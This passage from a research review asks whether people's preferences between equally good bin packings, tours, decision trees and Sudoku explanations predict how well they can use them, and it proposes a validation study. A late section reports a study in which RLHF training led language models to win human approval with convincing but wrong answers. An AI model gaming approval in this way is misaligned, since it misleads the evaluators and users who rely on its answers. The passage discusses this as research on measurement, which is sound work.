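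MacGregor (2017), in *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, studied how particular clues mislead people. The experiments used pairs of tours through the same points, with lengths within 2% of each other. In the first experiment, 20 volunteers had ten seconds to say which tour was shorter. When only one tour crossed itself, they judged it longer 66% of the time, although it was nearly always slightly shorter. Avoiding crossings is generally a sound rule, because the shortest tour never crosses itself. The rule failed here because MacGregor had selected pairs in which a crossing was not a useful guide to length.

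In everyday life, neat packings may often be good ones, so people may have learned to associate neatness with quality. Two optimal packings are equally good, but people may still prefer the neater one and describe it as "easier to understand".

In a second experiment, one crossing mattered about as much as several. People called the tour without crossings shorter 67% of the time when the other tour had one crossing and 71% of the time when it had more than one. When one tour had a single crossing and the other had more, people showed no clear preference. If people judge packings the same way, a single out-of-place item might put them off as much as three would, and a measure that counts every misplaced item would describe their judgements poorly.

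The two studies found opposite results for area. Kyritsis and colleagues found that people were more likely to pick tours that enclosed a larger area, whereas MacGregor's participants judged the tour with the smaller area to be shorter in 62% of pairs in one experiment and 66% in another. In the first study, the tours differed in length, larger areas tended to go with shorter tours, and the area measure also penalised crossings. MacGregor's pairs isolate area better because the two tours were nearly equal in length and neither crossed itself.

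People's own explanations were only partly reliable. In the first experiment, 13 of the 20 volunteers said they took crossings as a sign of a longer tour. But three of those 13 picked the crossing tour as the shorter one in most pairs, perhaps because they mixed up the labels. Only six mentioned area or a related property. The written strategies from the packing study may have similar gaps, so they can suggest reasons for people's choices but can't confirm them.

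#### Making a solution and judging one

If people prefer packings that resemble their own method, their own solutions should match the ones they choose. *Indentations and Starting Points in Traveling Sales Tour Problems* (MacGregor, 2012) tested this for one property of tours, the number of indentations. An indentation is a place where the tour leaves the outer boundary to visit a point inside. Some of the problems had two optimal or very nearly optimal tours of practically equal length but with different numbers of indentations. The 20 participants found one of these tours in 60 cases, and in 41 of them (68%) it was the one with fewer indentations.

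The same people then compared pairs of optimal tours. They judged the one with fewer indentations to be shorter only 55% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. MacGregor concluded that having few indentations is a by-product of how people draw tours and not something they aim for. If so, people's habits when making a solution may not affect how they judge one.

The 55% figure is uncertain because there were 20 participants and they differed widely. Its 95% interval runs from about 43% to 67%, so the true figure could be as high as the 66% that the later study found for crossings. Also, the question was about length, and someone might find a tour with few indentations easier to follow without thinking it shorter.

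#### When looks are a good guide

Other studies found that attractive tours tend to be short. In *The aesthetic appeal of minimal structures* (Vickers, Lee and colleagues, 2006), people rated the beauty of 162 tours through 25 points. None of the tours crossed itself, and their lengths ranged from nearly optimal to 25% above the best known. The closer a tour was to the best known length, the more attractive people found it. This mattered more than the number of points inside the boundary or the number of points linked to their nearest neighbour. A formula using closeness to the best known length and the number of points inside the boundary gave predictions that correlated at 0.94 with the average ratings.

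Vickers and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which one group drew the shortest tour they could and another drew the most natural or attractive one. Several people in the two groups drew identical tours. But a few in the second group drew much longer ones, apparently because they wanted symmetrical shapes, including spirals.

Looks can therefore carry information when solutions differ in quality, so it would be wrong to dismiss a preference just because it follows looks. But we can't learn from ratings of beauty whether looks also indicate how easy a solution is to use.

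Of these route studies, Dry and Fontaine (2014), *Fast and Efficient Discrimination of Traveling Salesperson Problem Stimulus Difficulty*, comes closest to a direct test. Participants saw four sets of points and chose the one they would prefer to solve. The easier a set was for people to solve, the more often participants chose it. People can therefore recognise from a quick look what will be easy to do, at least on average.

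This supports the use of preferences, but the points had no tours drawn through them. A person looking at an unsolved problem is predicting their own effort, and they may know from experience what makes such problems hard. The packing question is about a finished solution, and "understanding" it could mean many things. Asking "Which of these packings would you rather check for mistakes?" would be closer to what Dry and Fontaine asked, and a researcher could compare the answers with how well people check the packings.

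### Preferred models and usable models

Machine learning researchers have been testing both preference and performance for longer. Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility by performance alone, so one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. By this definition, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is highly comprehensible, because anyone can apply it without error, though nobody should believe it. People forced to choose between that rule and a sensible but complicated forecast might pick either, depending on whether they thought about using the rule or believing it.

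#### One group, two kinds of measure

The most useful comparison is *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), because the same people used the models and judged them. A classification tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in an answer, and the trees in this survey sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Respondents first used trees to classify an animal, say what would change its class, check a statement against the tree and find an unusual property of a class. They then rated whole trees and compared trees in pairs. Of the 69 respondents, 52 completed all the tasks.

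| Change to the tree | What people preferred | What happened when they used such trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten leaves instead of four | Over 90% preferred four | More leaves slowed answers to harder questions but had little effect on accuracy |
| Three branches at each split instead of two | People with clear preferences split about evenly | More branches slowed answers to harder questions |
| A diagram instead of plain text | A strong preference for the diagram | No test |
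| An orderly layout instead of a random one | 42% preferred the orderly one, under 10% the random one | No test |

Preference and performance agree in the first row, but only on speed. They differ in the second, where many people preferred the kind of tree that tended to slow them down. This may be partly because the pairwise comparison used only one pair of trees, and the tree with more branches at each split was also shallower. The last two rows contain only preference results, and Piltaver and colleagues recommend testing the effect of layout with objective measures.

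How quickly people answered depended most on how far down the tree they had to read. When the answer was near the top, the number of leaves hardly mattered. How far someone has to read depends on the question, so a person comparing two whole trees can't take this into account unless they know which questions they will have to answer. The same applies to packings. Solution 2 has a single item in bin B, so it may be better for someone who only needs to know what is in B, even if Solution 1 is easier to understand as a whole.

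The survey also shows how the choice of task can hide a difference. People classified animals correctly 98% of the time, so a better tree could hardly have improved their accuracy. They discovered unusual properties correctly only 73% of the time, and experts were right more often than students (89% against 64%). A test of packings therefore needs tasks that people sometimes get wrong.

#### Conflicting results about size and format

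Piltaver and colleagues also describe two earlier studies, one of preferences and one of performance. In the first, by Allahyari and Lavesson, 50 students compared pairs of models from three programs that learn trees and three that learn rules, and judged the trees more understandable. In the second, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), business students with no experience of such models used them to classify cases, check statements and decide whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence, and the results favoured decision tables, which list each combination of conditions in a grid.

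These results are compatible, because the students in the preference study never saw a table. But a designer who relied on that study alone would have chosen trees without learning that another format might serve users better, since a pairwise judgement covers only the two options shown.

Later researchers have drawn different conclusions about size from the preference study. Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence that complex models are harder to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, cite it among studies in which larger models can be more interpretable. Both can be true if people preferred smaller models overall but larger ones in some cases. Lage and colleagues contrast such findings with an experiment on house prices in which people found it harder to work out what longer models would predict. They suggest that differences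 in the definition of interpretability, the models, the tasks or the subject matter could explain the disagreement.

The researchers tested only one kind of model, sets of logical rules, but varied the tasks and the subject matter. Participants read rules about what food or medicine to give an alien. They worked out what the rules recommended, checked a recommendation, or decided whether changing one fact would alter whether a recommendation was correct. The researchers measured accuracy and time. Before revealing whether each answer was right, they also asked how difficult the question had been. Adding new intermediate concepts affected performance most, followed by adding length and then repeating terms. This order was the same across the tasks and for both food and medicine.

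The study used aliens to limit the effect of familiarity. Nobody has prior beliefs about what an alien should eat, so people had to rely on the rules they were given.

Lage and colleagues also mention a study of medical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased users' trust but made them rely on the system too much. Similarly, if a packing seems to follow a familiar rule, people may trust it and stop checking. They would then call it easier to understand but be less likely to notice that one of its bins is too full.

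### A validation test for packings

Pegler and colleagues suggest that future participants could complete partly finished packings, verify constraints, find errors or adapt a packing to new requirements. Using these tasks with both the preferred and the rejected packing of each pair would test the preference measure directly.

The first stage would collect preferences from many people on the same pairs, because too few people judged each pair in the existing data. If 60% of people prefer one packing, a majority of 50 judges would choose it about 90% of the time.

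New participants would do the second stage, because someone who has already called Solution 1 easier may remember the instance or try harder on that solution to justify their choice. Each new participant would work with only one packing from each pair, since the first would reveal the bins and items of the second. A coin toss would decide which packing they get, and everyone would work with some preferred and some rejected packings.

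#### Matching the tasks

The tasks must be equally demanding apart from the packing itself. In the running example, this is possible for both checking and repairing.

For the checking task, the researcher plants an error by swapping the 40 in bin B with the 30 in bin C in Solution 1, and the 20 in bin A with the 10 in bin C in Solution 2. In both packings, bin C then holds two items totaling 50, which is 10 over its capacity, while the other bins stay within capacity. Checking all three bins takes three additions in either packing, so if people find the error more often in one of them, the amount of arithmetic is not the reason. Participants should also see some packings without errors, because otherwise they could score well by always reporting an error.

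For the repair task, the capacity of bin A falls from 100 to 90. The best possible total is now 190, and both solutions can reach it by moving a 40 from A to C, moving the 30 from C to A, and taking out the 10. Solution 1 then has 60 and 30 in A, and Solution 2 has 40, 30 and 20. Because the repair is identical, a difference in speed or success would reflect how easily people can see the repair in each solution.

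Completing a packing is harder to match for difficulty across two solutions. Suppose participants see only the contents of bin A and have to fill B and C. In Solution 1, four items remain and two different arrangements are optimal. In Solution 2, three items remain and only one arrangement works. The two tasks then differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to how clear the original packing was. Completion also favours greedy-like packings, because people who follow their own largest-first habit will often reproduce one without having understood the part they saw. The task is still worth including, but a result that appears only there would be weak support for the preference measure.

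Two further variations would separate the rival explanations. The researcher could show half of the packings in sorted displays and half in shuffled ones, to test whether a tidy display helps people understand a packing or only makes them like it more. Participants could also practise different packing methods beforehand, as in the experiment proposed earlier on practice and preferences. If greedy-like packings are easier to repair only for people who practised the greedy method, the advantage of these packings comes from familiarity.

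#### How many people it would take

The variation in response times from the packing study gives a rough idea of the size needed. After allowing for each person's overall speed and the measured properties, the logarithm of the response time had a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.411$. If half of the tasks use preferred packings and half use rejected ones, the number of tasks needed for 80% power is about

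$$T = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in average log time. If people are 10% faster with preferred packings, $\delta$ is 0.105 and the study needs about 480 tasks, or 40 people with 12 tasks each. A 5% advantage needs about 2,000 tasks. Repairing a packing will probably vary more in time than judging one, and doubling $\sigma$ would quadruple these numbers.

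Comparing accuracy would take a similar effort. Detecting a difference between finding 80% and 70% of the errors would take about 290 checks of each kind of packing, if the checks were independent.

Disagreement between people makes a difference in speed much harder to detect. Suppose everyone works 10% faster with whichever packing they find easier, and 60% find Solution 1 easier. Solution 1's average advantage is then only about 2%, because the 40% who work faster with Solution 2 cancel out most of the benefit. Detecting that advantage would take about 12,000 tasks. If 80% find Solution 1 easier, the average advantage is about 6%, and 1,300 tasks are enough.

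The test should therefore use mostly pairs with a clear favourite, plus some with an even split, where the preference measure predicts no average difference in performance. If the gap in performance grows with the gap in popularity, the measure captures something useful. If performance differs just as much in the evenly split pairs, people's choices don't reflect whatever makes one packing easier to use.

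#### What the results would mean

Several outcomes are plausible, and they call for different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion about the preference measure |
| --- | --- |
| People check and repair preferred packings faster and at least as accurately | Preferences are a good substitute for testing these tasks |
| No difference, with an interval narrow enough to exclude a useful advantage | Preferences reflect taste or familiarity more than usable understanding |
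| People are faster with preferred packings but miss more errors | Preferred packings inspire too much confidence |
| The advantage appears only after practice with the greedy method | Preferences are informative for users who already pack that way |
| Sorting the display improves performance, but choosing the preferred packing does not | Part of the preference for tidiness is justified, but the rest of the measure is not |
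| People do better with the rejected packings | Preferences are misleading for these tasks |

A non-significant result alone would not belong in the second row. With only 480 tasks, the 95% interval around a difference of zero would run from about 7% slower to 7% faster, so there could still be an advantage worth having. Before the study, the researcher should decide how large an advantage would matter to users and recruit enough people to rule it out.

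The researcher should also report how often people find planted errors alongside how long they take. A person who glances at a greedy-like packing and assumes that it fits will record an excellent time but miss a planted error in bin C. A warehouse manager would probably accept a few extra seconds per packing if fewer overfilled bins went unnoticed.

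## Using the judgements to choose what to show

Pegler and colleagues suggest that software could use people's judgements by sorting the bins and items on the screen, breaking ties between optimal packings in favour of the simpler one, re-ranking a shortlist before showing it, or subtracting a small penalty for complexity during the search. Their data support sorting and tie-breaking. Participants judged only optimal packings, so the data don't support re-ranking or penalties that place a worse packing ahead of a better one.

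### Sorting and tie-breaking

Sorting changes only the display, so it can't lower the score. The bins and items should be sorted in the same direction, which the visual-order measure doesn't check. Designers should keep an order that already means something. For example, a loader who fills lorries in order of departure may need that order more than a tidy list. The abstract bins in the experiment had no meaningful order.

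Tie-breaking relies on the same comparison that participants made, between two optimal packings of one instance. It takes two runs of the solver. The first finds the best possible total, $T^*$. The second considers only packings with that total and looks for the one with the lowest heuristic-related complexity. The second run is easy to set up because the greedy packing $g$ is known in advance, which turns the measure into a plain sum:

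$$HC = \sum_{g_{ij}=0} x_{ij} + \sum_{g_{ij}=1} (1-x_{ij}).$$

In the running example, the second run returns Solution 1 without listing the other four optimal packings. Compositional complexity contains logarithms of the items' shares, so it is simpler to list the optimal packings first and then score each one. A program that uses both measures can weight them by the confirmatory coefficients, 0.314 and 0.234, if it first divides each measure by its standard deviation in the study.

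Many users will still find a different packing easier than the one shown. If two packings are two standard deviations apart in heuristic-related complexity and otherwise alike, the coefficients predict that about 65% of people will choose the more greedy-like one as easier. But tie-breaking takes only computing time, so even a modest majority is reason enough to do it.

### What a penalty can cost

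A penalty combines both goals in one score, $T - \lambda\,HC$, where $T$ is the total packed size, $HC$ is the heuristic-related complexity, and $\lambda$ is the most packed size that can be lost to remove one link of difference from the greedy packing. If $\lambda$ is small enough, the penalty only breaks ties between packings with the same total. In the study's instances, different totals are at least 5 units apart, and $HC$ can't exceed 18 because there are at most nine items. Any $\lambda$ below 5/18 (about 0.28) therefore guarantees an optimal packing.

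A large $\lambda$ can make the program waste space. In the earlier case of one bin of 100 and items of 70, 60 and 40, the optimal packing has a complexity of 3. With $\lambda = 11$, it scores 67, while the greedy packing, which holds only the 70, scores 70. The program therefore chooses the greedy packing and leaves 30 units of the bin empty.

Re-ranking carries the same risk if the shortlist includes packings that are only nearly optimal. For example, ranking by compositional complexity alone would put a copy of Solution 1 with its smallest item removed above Solution 1 itself. Re-ranking only packings with exactly equal scores avoids the problem. To justify a larger penalty, researchers would have to show people pairs of packings with unequal, clearly stated scores and measure how much space people would give up for clarity.

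### Learning one person's weights

Average coefficients suit some users badly, particularly for composition, where about a quarter of people seem to have the opposite preference. A program can instead learn each user's preferences from their choices. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (AAAI 2026), Foschini, Defresne and colleagues did this for explanations of Sudoku puzzles, using a method they call MACHOP (Multi-Armed Choice Perceptron).

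Each explanation justifies one number in the grid using some of the numbers already there (facts) and some of the puzzle's rules (constraints). The same number usually has several valid explanations. In the paper's example, a 6 belongs in the top left cell of the bottom right block. One explanation uses the other eight numbers in that block, which leave only the 6. Another uses the row, which needs a 6. Both neighbouring blocks already contain a 6, so the row's 6 must go in the bottom right block, where a 7 and a 2 occupy the row's other two cells.

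| | Facts | Block constraints | Row constraints | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First explanation | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Second explanation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

A common approach is to show the explanation with the fewest facts and constraints, which here is the second. Foschini and colleagues consider the first easier to understand, although it is longer.

MACHOP gives every explanation $y$ a score, which is a weighted sum of its features:

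$$f_w(y) = w_1\phi_1(y) + w_2\phi_2(y) + \dots$$

Here $\phi_i(y)$ is the count for feature $i$ and $w_i$ is how much the user dislikes each additional one. Lower scores are better. This is the same kind of sum that the packing model puts into the Bradley–Terry formula, but with separate weights for each person. When the user prefers explanation $y^+$ to explanation $y^-$, the program changes the weights to

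$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\big(\phi(y^-) - \phi(y^+)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A feature becomes more costly if the rejected explanation had more of it, and less costly if the chosen one did. If the user has no preference, the weights stay the same.

Suppose all weights start at 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. The two explanations have features (8, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 1), so they score 9 and 7, and the program ranks the second one higher. The user picks the first. The difference in features is (−4, 1, 1), and the new weights are

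$$(1, 1, 1) + 0.2 \times (-4, 1, 1) = (0.2,\ 1.2,\ 1.2).$$

One answer has reversed the ranking, since the first explanation now scores 8 × 0.2 + 1.2 = 2.8 and the second scores 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.2 + 1.2 = 4.4.

The example also shows how sensitive the rule is to scale. The weight for facts moved four times as far as the others because the explanations differed by four facts. With a learning rate of 0.3, that weight would have dropped to −0.2, and the program would have started to reward explanations with more facts. Foschini and colleagues define the best explanation using only positive weights, but the update rule alone doesn't keep the weights positive.

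They reduce the problem by rescaling each feature. The version that worked best on average divides a feature by the larger of its two values in the current pair. If zero is the bottom of each scale, the features of the two explanations become (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1, 1). With equal weights, the scores are now 1.5 and 2.5, so the first explanation ranks higher before the user has answered anything. Equal weights are therefore not a neutral starting point, because the ranking they produce depends on the scaling.

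### Choosing the next pair

People will answer only a limited number of questions, so the program should avoid asking ones that teach it little. MACHOP builds on an older method, the Choice Perceptron, which picks the explanation with the best current score as the first of the pair. The second, $y^2$, is the explanation that minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,f_w(y^2) - \gamma\,\alpha(y^2, y^1), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{t},$$

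where $t$ is the number of the question and $\alpha$ adds up the differences between the two explanations over all features. For the first question, $\gamma$ is 1 and only the difference matters. By the fiftieth, it is 0.02, so the method nearly always offers its second favourite.

Foschini and colleagues noticed that this second favourite was often no better than the first on any feature. Almost anyone would choose the first, so the answer was uninformative. MACHOP therefore requires the second explanation to be better on at least one feature. This assumes that, all else being equal, fewer facts and constraints are always better.

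MACHOP also gives some differences more weight than others when it looks for a contrasting explanation. The weight for feature $i$ is

$$u_i = q_i + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln |Q|}{N_i}},$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of questions so far, $N_i$ is how many of those pairs differed in feature $i$, and $q_i$ is how often the user then chose the explanation with less of it. Suppose that, after 20 questions, 16 pairs differed in the number of facts and the user chose fewer facts in 12 of them. The weight for facts is 0.75 + 0.87 = 1.62. If only two pairs differed in row constraints and the user chose fewer once, the weight for row constraints is 0.50 + 2.45 = 2.95. The next pair is therefore more likely to differ in row constraints, because the program has hardly tested them.

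In simulations, this weighting made the explanations score about 40% better relative to the best available ones. The full method had an average relative regret of 0.4 on Sudoku, compared with 2.0 for the Choice Perceptron. A regret of 0.4 means that the chosen explanation scored 40% worse than the best one under the user's true weights. The simulated users gave wrong answers 10% of the time, but their preferences were weighted sums. A real person might, for example, dislike row constraints only when an explanation also has many facts, which no weighted sum can represent.

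### The test with thirty people

Thirty people then tried both methods on Sudoku. After 10, 30 and 50 questions, they compared the learned explanations with the smallest ones on a new puzzle with 56 steps. Each person judged about 400 pairs, which took 45 to 90 minutes.

| Questions answered | MACHOP: learned | MACHOP: smallest | MACHOP: no preference | Choice Perceptron: learned | Choice Perceptron: smallest | Choice Perceptron: no preference |
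| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 22.6% | 16.2% | 63.3% | 20.5% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 18.5% | 44.8% | 33.2% | 22.1% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 14.3% | 38.8% | 42.5% | 18.7% |

After 50 questions, people chose MACHOP's explanations more than five times as often as the smallest ones. Most of the improvement came between the tenth and thirtieth questions. The Choice Perceptron got worse after the thirtieth, and Foschini and colleagues suspect it had concentrated too much on explanations it already rated highly.

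After only 10 questions, the smallest explanations were clearly ahead with both methods. A product that used learned weights this early would probably annoy its users. It could keep showing a sensible default until it has about 30 answers, or start from average weights and adjust them gradually. For packings, it could start from the confirmatory coefficients. A packing program might also need fewer questions than the Sudoku one, because it would have far fewer weights to learn. The Sudoku program uses twelve features, according to an extended version of the paper (2025).

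The extended version also reports that, after 50 questions, the share of learned explanations that people chose ranged from 44.6% for one participant to 92.9% for another. Part of this spread may come from people whose choices were less consistent or less well described by a weighted sum.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning individual tastes. Most people may agree that facts are easier to take in than constraints, in which case they would also prefer explanations chosen with one set of weights for everyone to the smallest explanations. A direct test would show each participant explanations based on their own weights beside explanations based on someone else's. Participants only chose between explanations, so the experiment also can't show whether the learned ones helped anyone solve a Sudoku.

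### Formulas that follow the user's choices

ML-PIE, a formula-learning system that Virgolin and colleagues tested on 61 engineering students in 2021, is an earlier example of learning from a person's choices. It uses genetic programming, which improves a population of formulas by repeatedly combining and changing them. Each run evolved a population of 256 formulas over 50 generations and took about ten minutes. During the run, the student kept choosing the more interpretable of two formulas, and a neural network learned to predict those choices from six features, such as the number of operations.

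The search optimised both accuracy and the network's estimate of interpretability, without fixing a penalty in advance. It produced a set of formulas in which any gain in accuracy comes with a loss in estimated interpretability, and the user can pick a compromise from this set.

ML-PIE also chooses its questions adaptively. It makes ten predictions for each formula, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and bases its questions on the formulas whose predictions vary most. The idea is that the user's answer will be most useful where the estimate is least stable.

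At the end, students compared formulas from their own run with similarly accurate ones from other runs. For fairly complex formulas predicting house prices, they preferred their own by about 20% over formulas from a search that minimised length. For formulas predicting credit approval, they preferred those from the length-minimising search by about 7%. Virgolin and colleagues point out that the credit formulas were simple anyway, so a personal measure had less to improve. Among simpler formulas for either problem, the method made little difference.

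Personalisation may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. For house-price formulas in the middle of the range between accuracy and interpretability, the average error on new data was 28.93 with ML-PIE and 24.24 when the search minimised length. Virgolin and colleagues think this is because the network's estimates are noisy and keep changing during the search.

To see how much students differed, the researchers had each student's network rank about 9,000 formulas. They compared the rankings on a scale where 0 means identical, 1 is what random ordering would give, and 1.5 means reversed. Two students' networks differed by only 0.13 on average, although some pairs differed greatly. The networks' rankings differed from a ranking by formula length by 0.25 on average. This suggests a shared measure could capture much of what the students had in common and still do better than length. But every network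 first learned from the same general formula for interpretability, which would have made their rankings more alike.

That general formula came from Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, who had measured performance instead of preference. In an online survey, 334 people answered questions such as what a formula's output would be for given inputs, and stated how confident they were. The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into one score and fitted it with

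$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{nao} - 4.5\,n_{naoc}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the size of the formula being scored, $n_o$ is the number of operations, $n_{nao}$ is the number that go beyond basic arithmetic, such as a sine, and $n_{naoc}$ counts such operations applied directly to one another. Adding a variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while taking the sine of an expression lowers it by at least 4.1. The scoring formula explained only about half of the variation in the scores, but it shows that a search can optimize for measured performance from the start.

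In the 2021 experiment, students preferred ML-PIE's more complex formulas to those based on the survey by about 15% for house prices and 10% for credit. Nobody tested which formulas the students could work with better. Since ML-PIE learned from preferences and the survey measured performance, the preferred formulas could have been harder to use.

A later study makes the preference result look less secure. *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, 2024) tested a more general version of ML-PIE with 42 students, who tended to prefer the formulas that were not personalised. The students gave about 50 answers per run, half as many as in 2021, and the new version described formulas with more features, so it had to learn more from fewer answers. The personalised formulas did better among students who gave many answers.

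Nadizar and colleagues also found that choosing questions by uncertainty was rarely better than choosing them at random. In one simulation, it did better only after 200 to 400 answers, far more than the students gave. This is compatible with the MACHOP results, because a neural network trained on few answers probably estimates its own uncertainty poorly, whereas MACHOP only has to count how often it has tested each feature. Anyone designing such a system should still compare adaptive questions with random ones before relying on them.

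### When the measure becomes the target

A learned preference is an imperfect measure of how easy something is to use, so a search can pick packings that the measure overrates. Suppose each packing's apparent clarity is its real ease of use plus an unrelated error, and both vary equally. If a program picks the apparently clearer of two packings, its choice will look 0.80 standard deviations of real ease better than average but be only 0.40 better. If it picks the apparently clearest of 100, its choice will look 3.55 better and be 1.77 better. More searching still helps here, but the gap between apparent and real improvement grows from 0.40 to 1.77.

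The result can be worse if the search finds packings that score well for the wrong reason. For example, if people prefer packings that they trust too much to check, the program will learn to produce more of them.

Language models provide direct evidence of this problem. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this training raised human approval by 6.0% to 9.4% on question answering, depending on the reward, and by 14.3% on programming, but barely improved correctness. People also made more mistakes when they evaluated the answers and were more likely to accept wrong ones with confidence. When the researchers used a reward that better matched the real goal, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often.

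A language model can gain approval by making a wrong answer convincing, but a program that only breaks ties among optimal packings can't return a suboptimal one. At worst, it chooses a packing that looks clear but is hard to check or change. A program with a large penalty, or one that writes its own explanations, could mislead people more.

Research on explanations has found similar gaps. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people read a language model's explanation of one answer and predicted its answers to related questions. How plausible an explanation seemed was unrelated to how accurate these predictions were. The researchers therefore warn that training models to please people may not make their explanations more useful.

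Satisfaction can also depend on how well people do at the task. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebo explanations, which gave them nothing to use. The actionable ones made people more accurate and earned them larger bonuses. But people who did well were more satisfied whatever the quality of their explanation, so a system trained on satisfaction might favour easy tasks.

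Preference and performance sometimes improve together. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three summaries of medical research written by experts and three personalised by a language model. They rated the personalised summaries higher and scored higher on comprehension questions after reading them. However, everyone read the expert summaries first and asked a chatbot at least three questions before reading each personalised one, so practice or the conversation itself could account for some of the gain. Chan and colleagues also warn that personalisation can introduce false statements and reinforce users' biases.

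They contrast their result with that of *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and Leroy, 2025). Readers in that study rated summaries by people and by language models similarly but understood the human ones better.

### Checking performance separately

The best safeguard is to measure performance separately and keep those measurements out of the training. For packings, researchers could use the checking and repair tasks proposed earlier. They should compare what the tuned program shows with what it would have shown without tuning, rather than comparing preferred packings with rejected ones.

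They should also test several strengths of tuning. One group could work with an optimal packing drawn at random, another with the best of five by the learned measure, and a third with the best of 100. If people like the packings more with each increase but are no better at finding errors with the best of 100 than with the best of five, the extra search is improving only appearances. If the tuning uses a penalty, they could run the same test with increasing values of $\lambda$ and report the lost space alongside the gain in performance.

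For Sudoku, a program could randomly show either the learned explanation or the smallest one at each step, then ask the user to find the next number of the same kind without help. This would compare the two kinds of explanation within the same person, which matters when everyone has different weights. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a related design, in which people predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations.

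Each round of checks needs new tasks and, ideally, new people. If developers keep adjusting a program until it passes the same ten error-finding tasks, the program may end up making only those errors easy to see.
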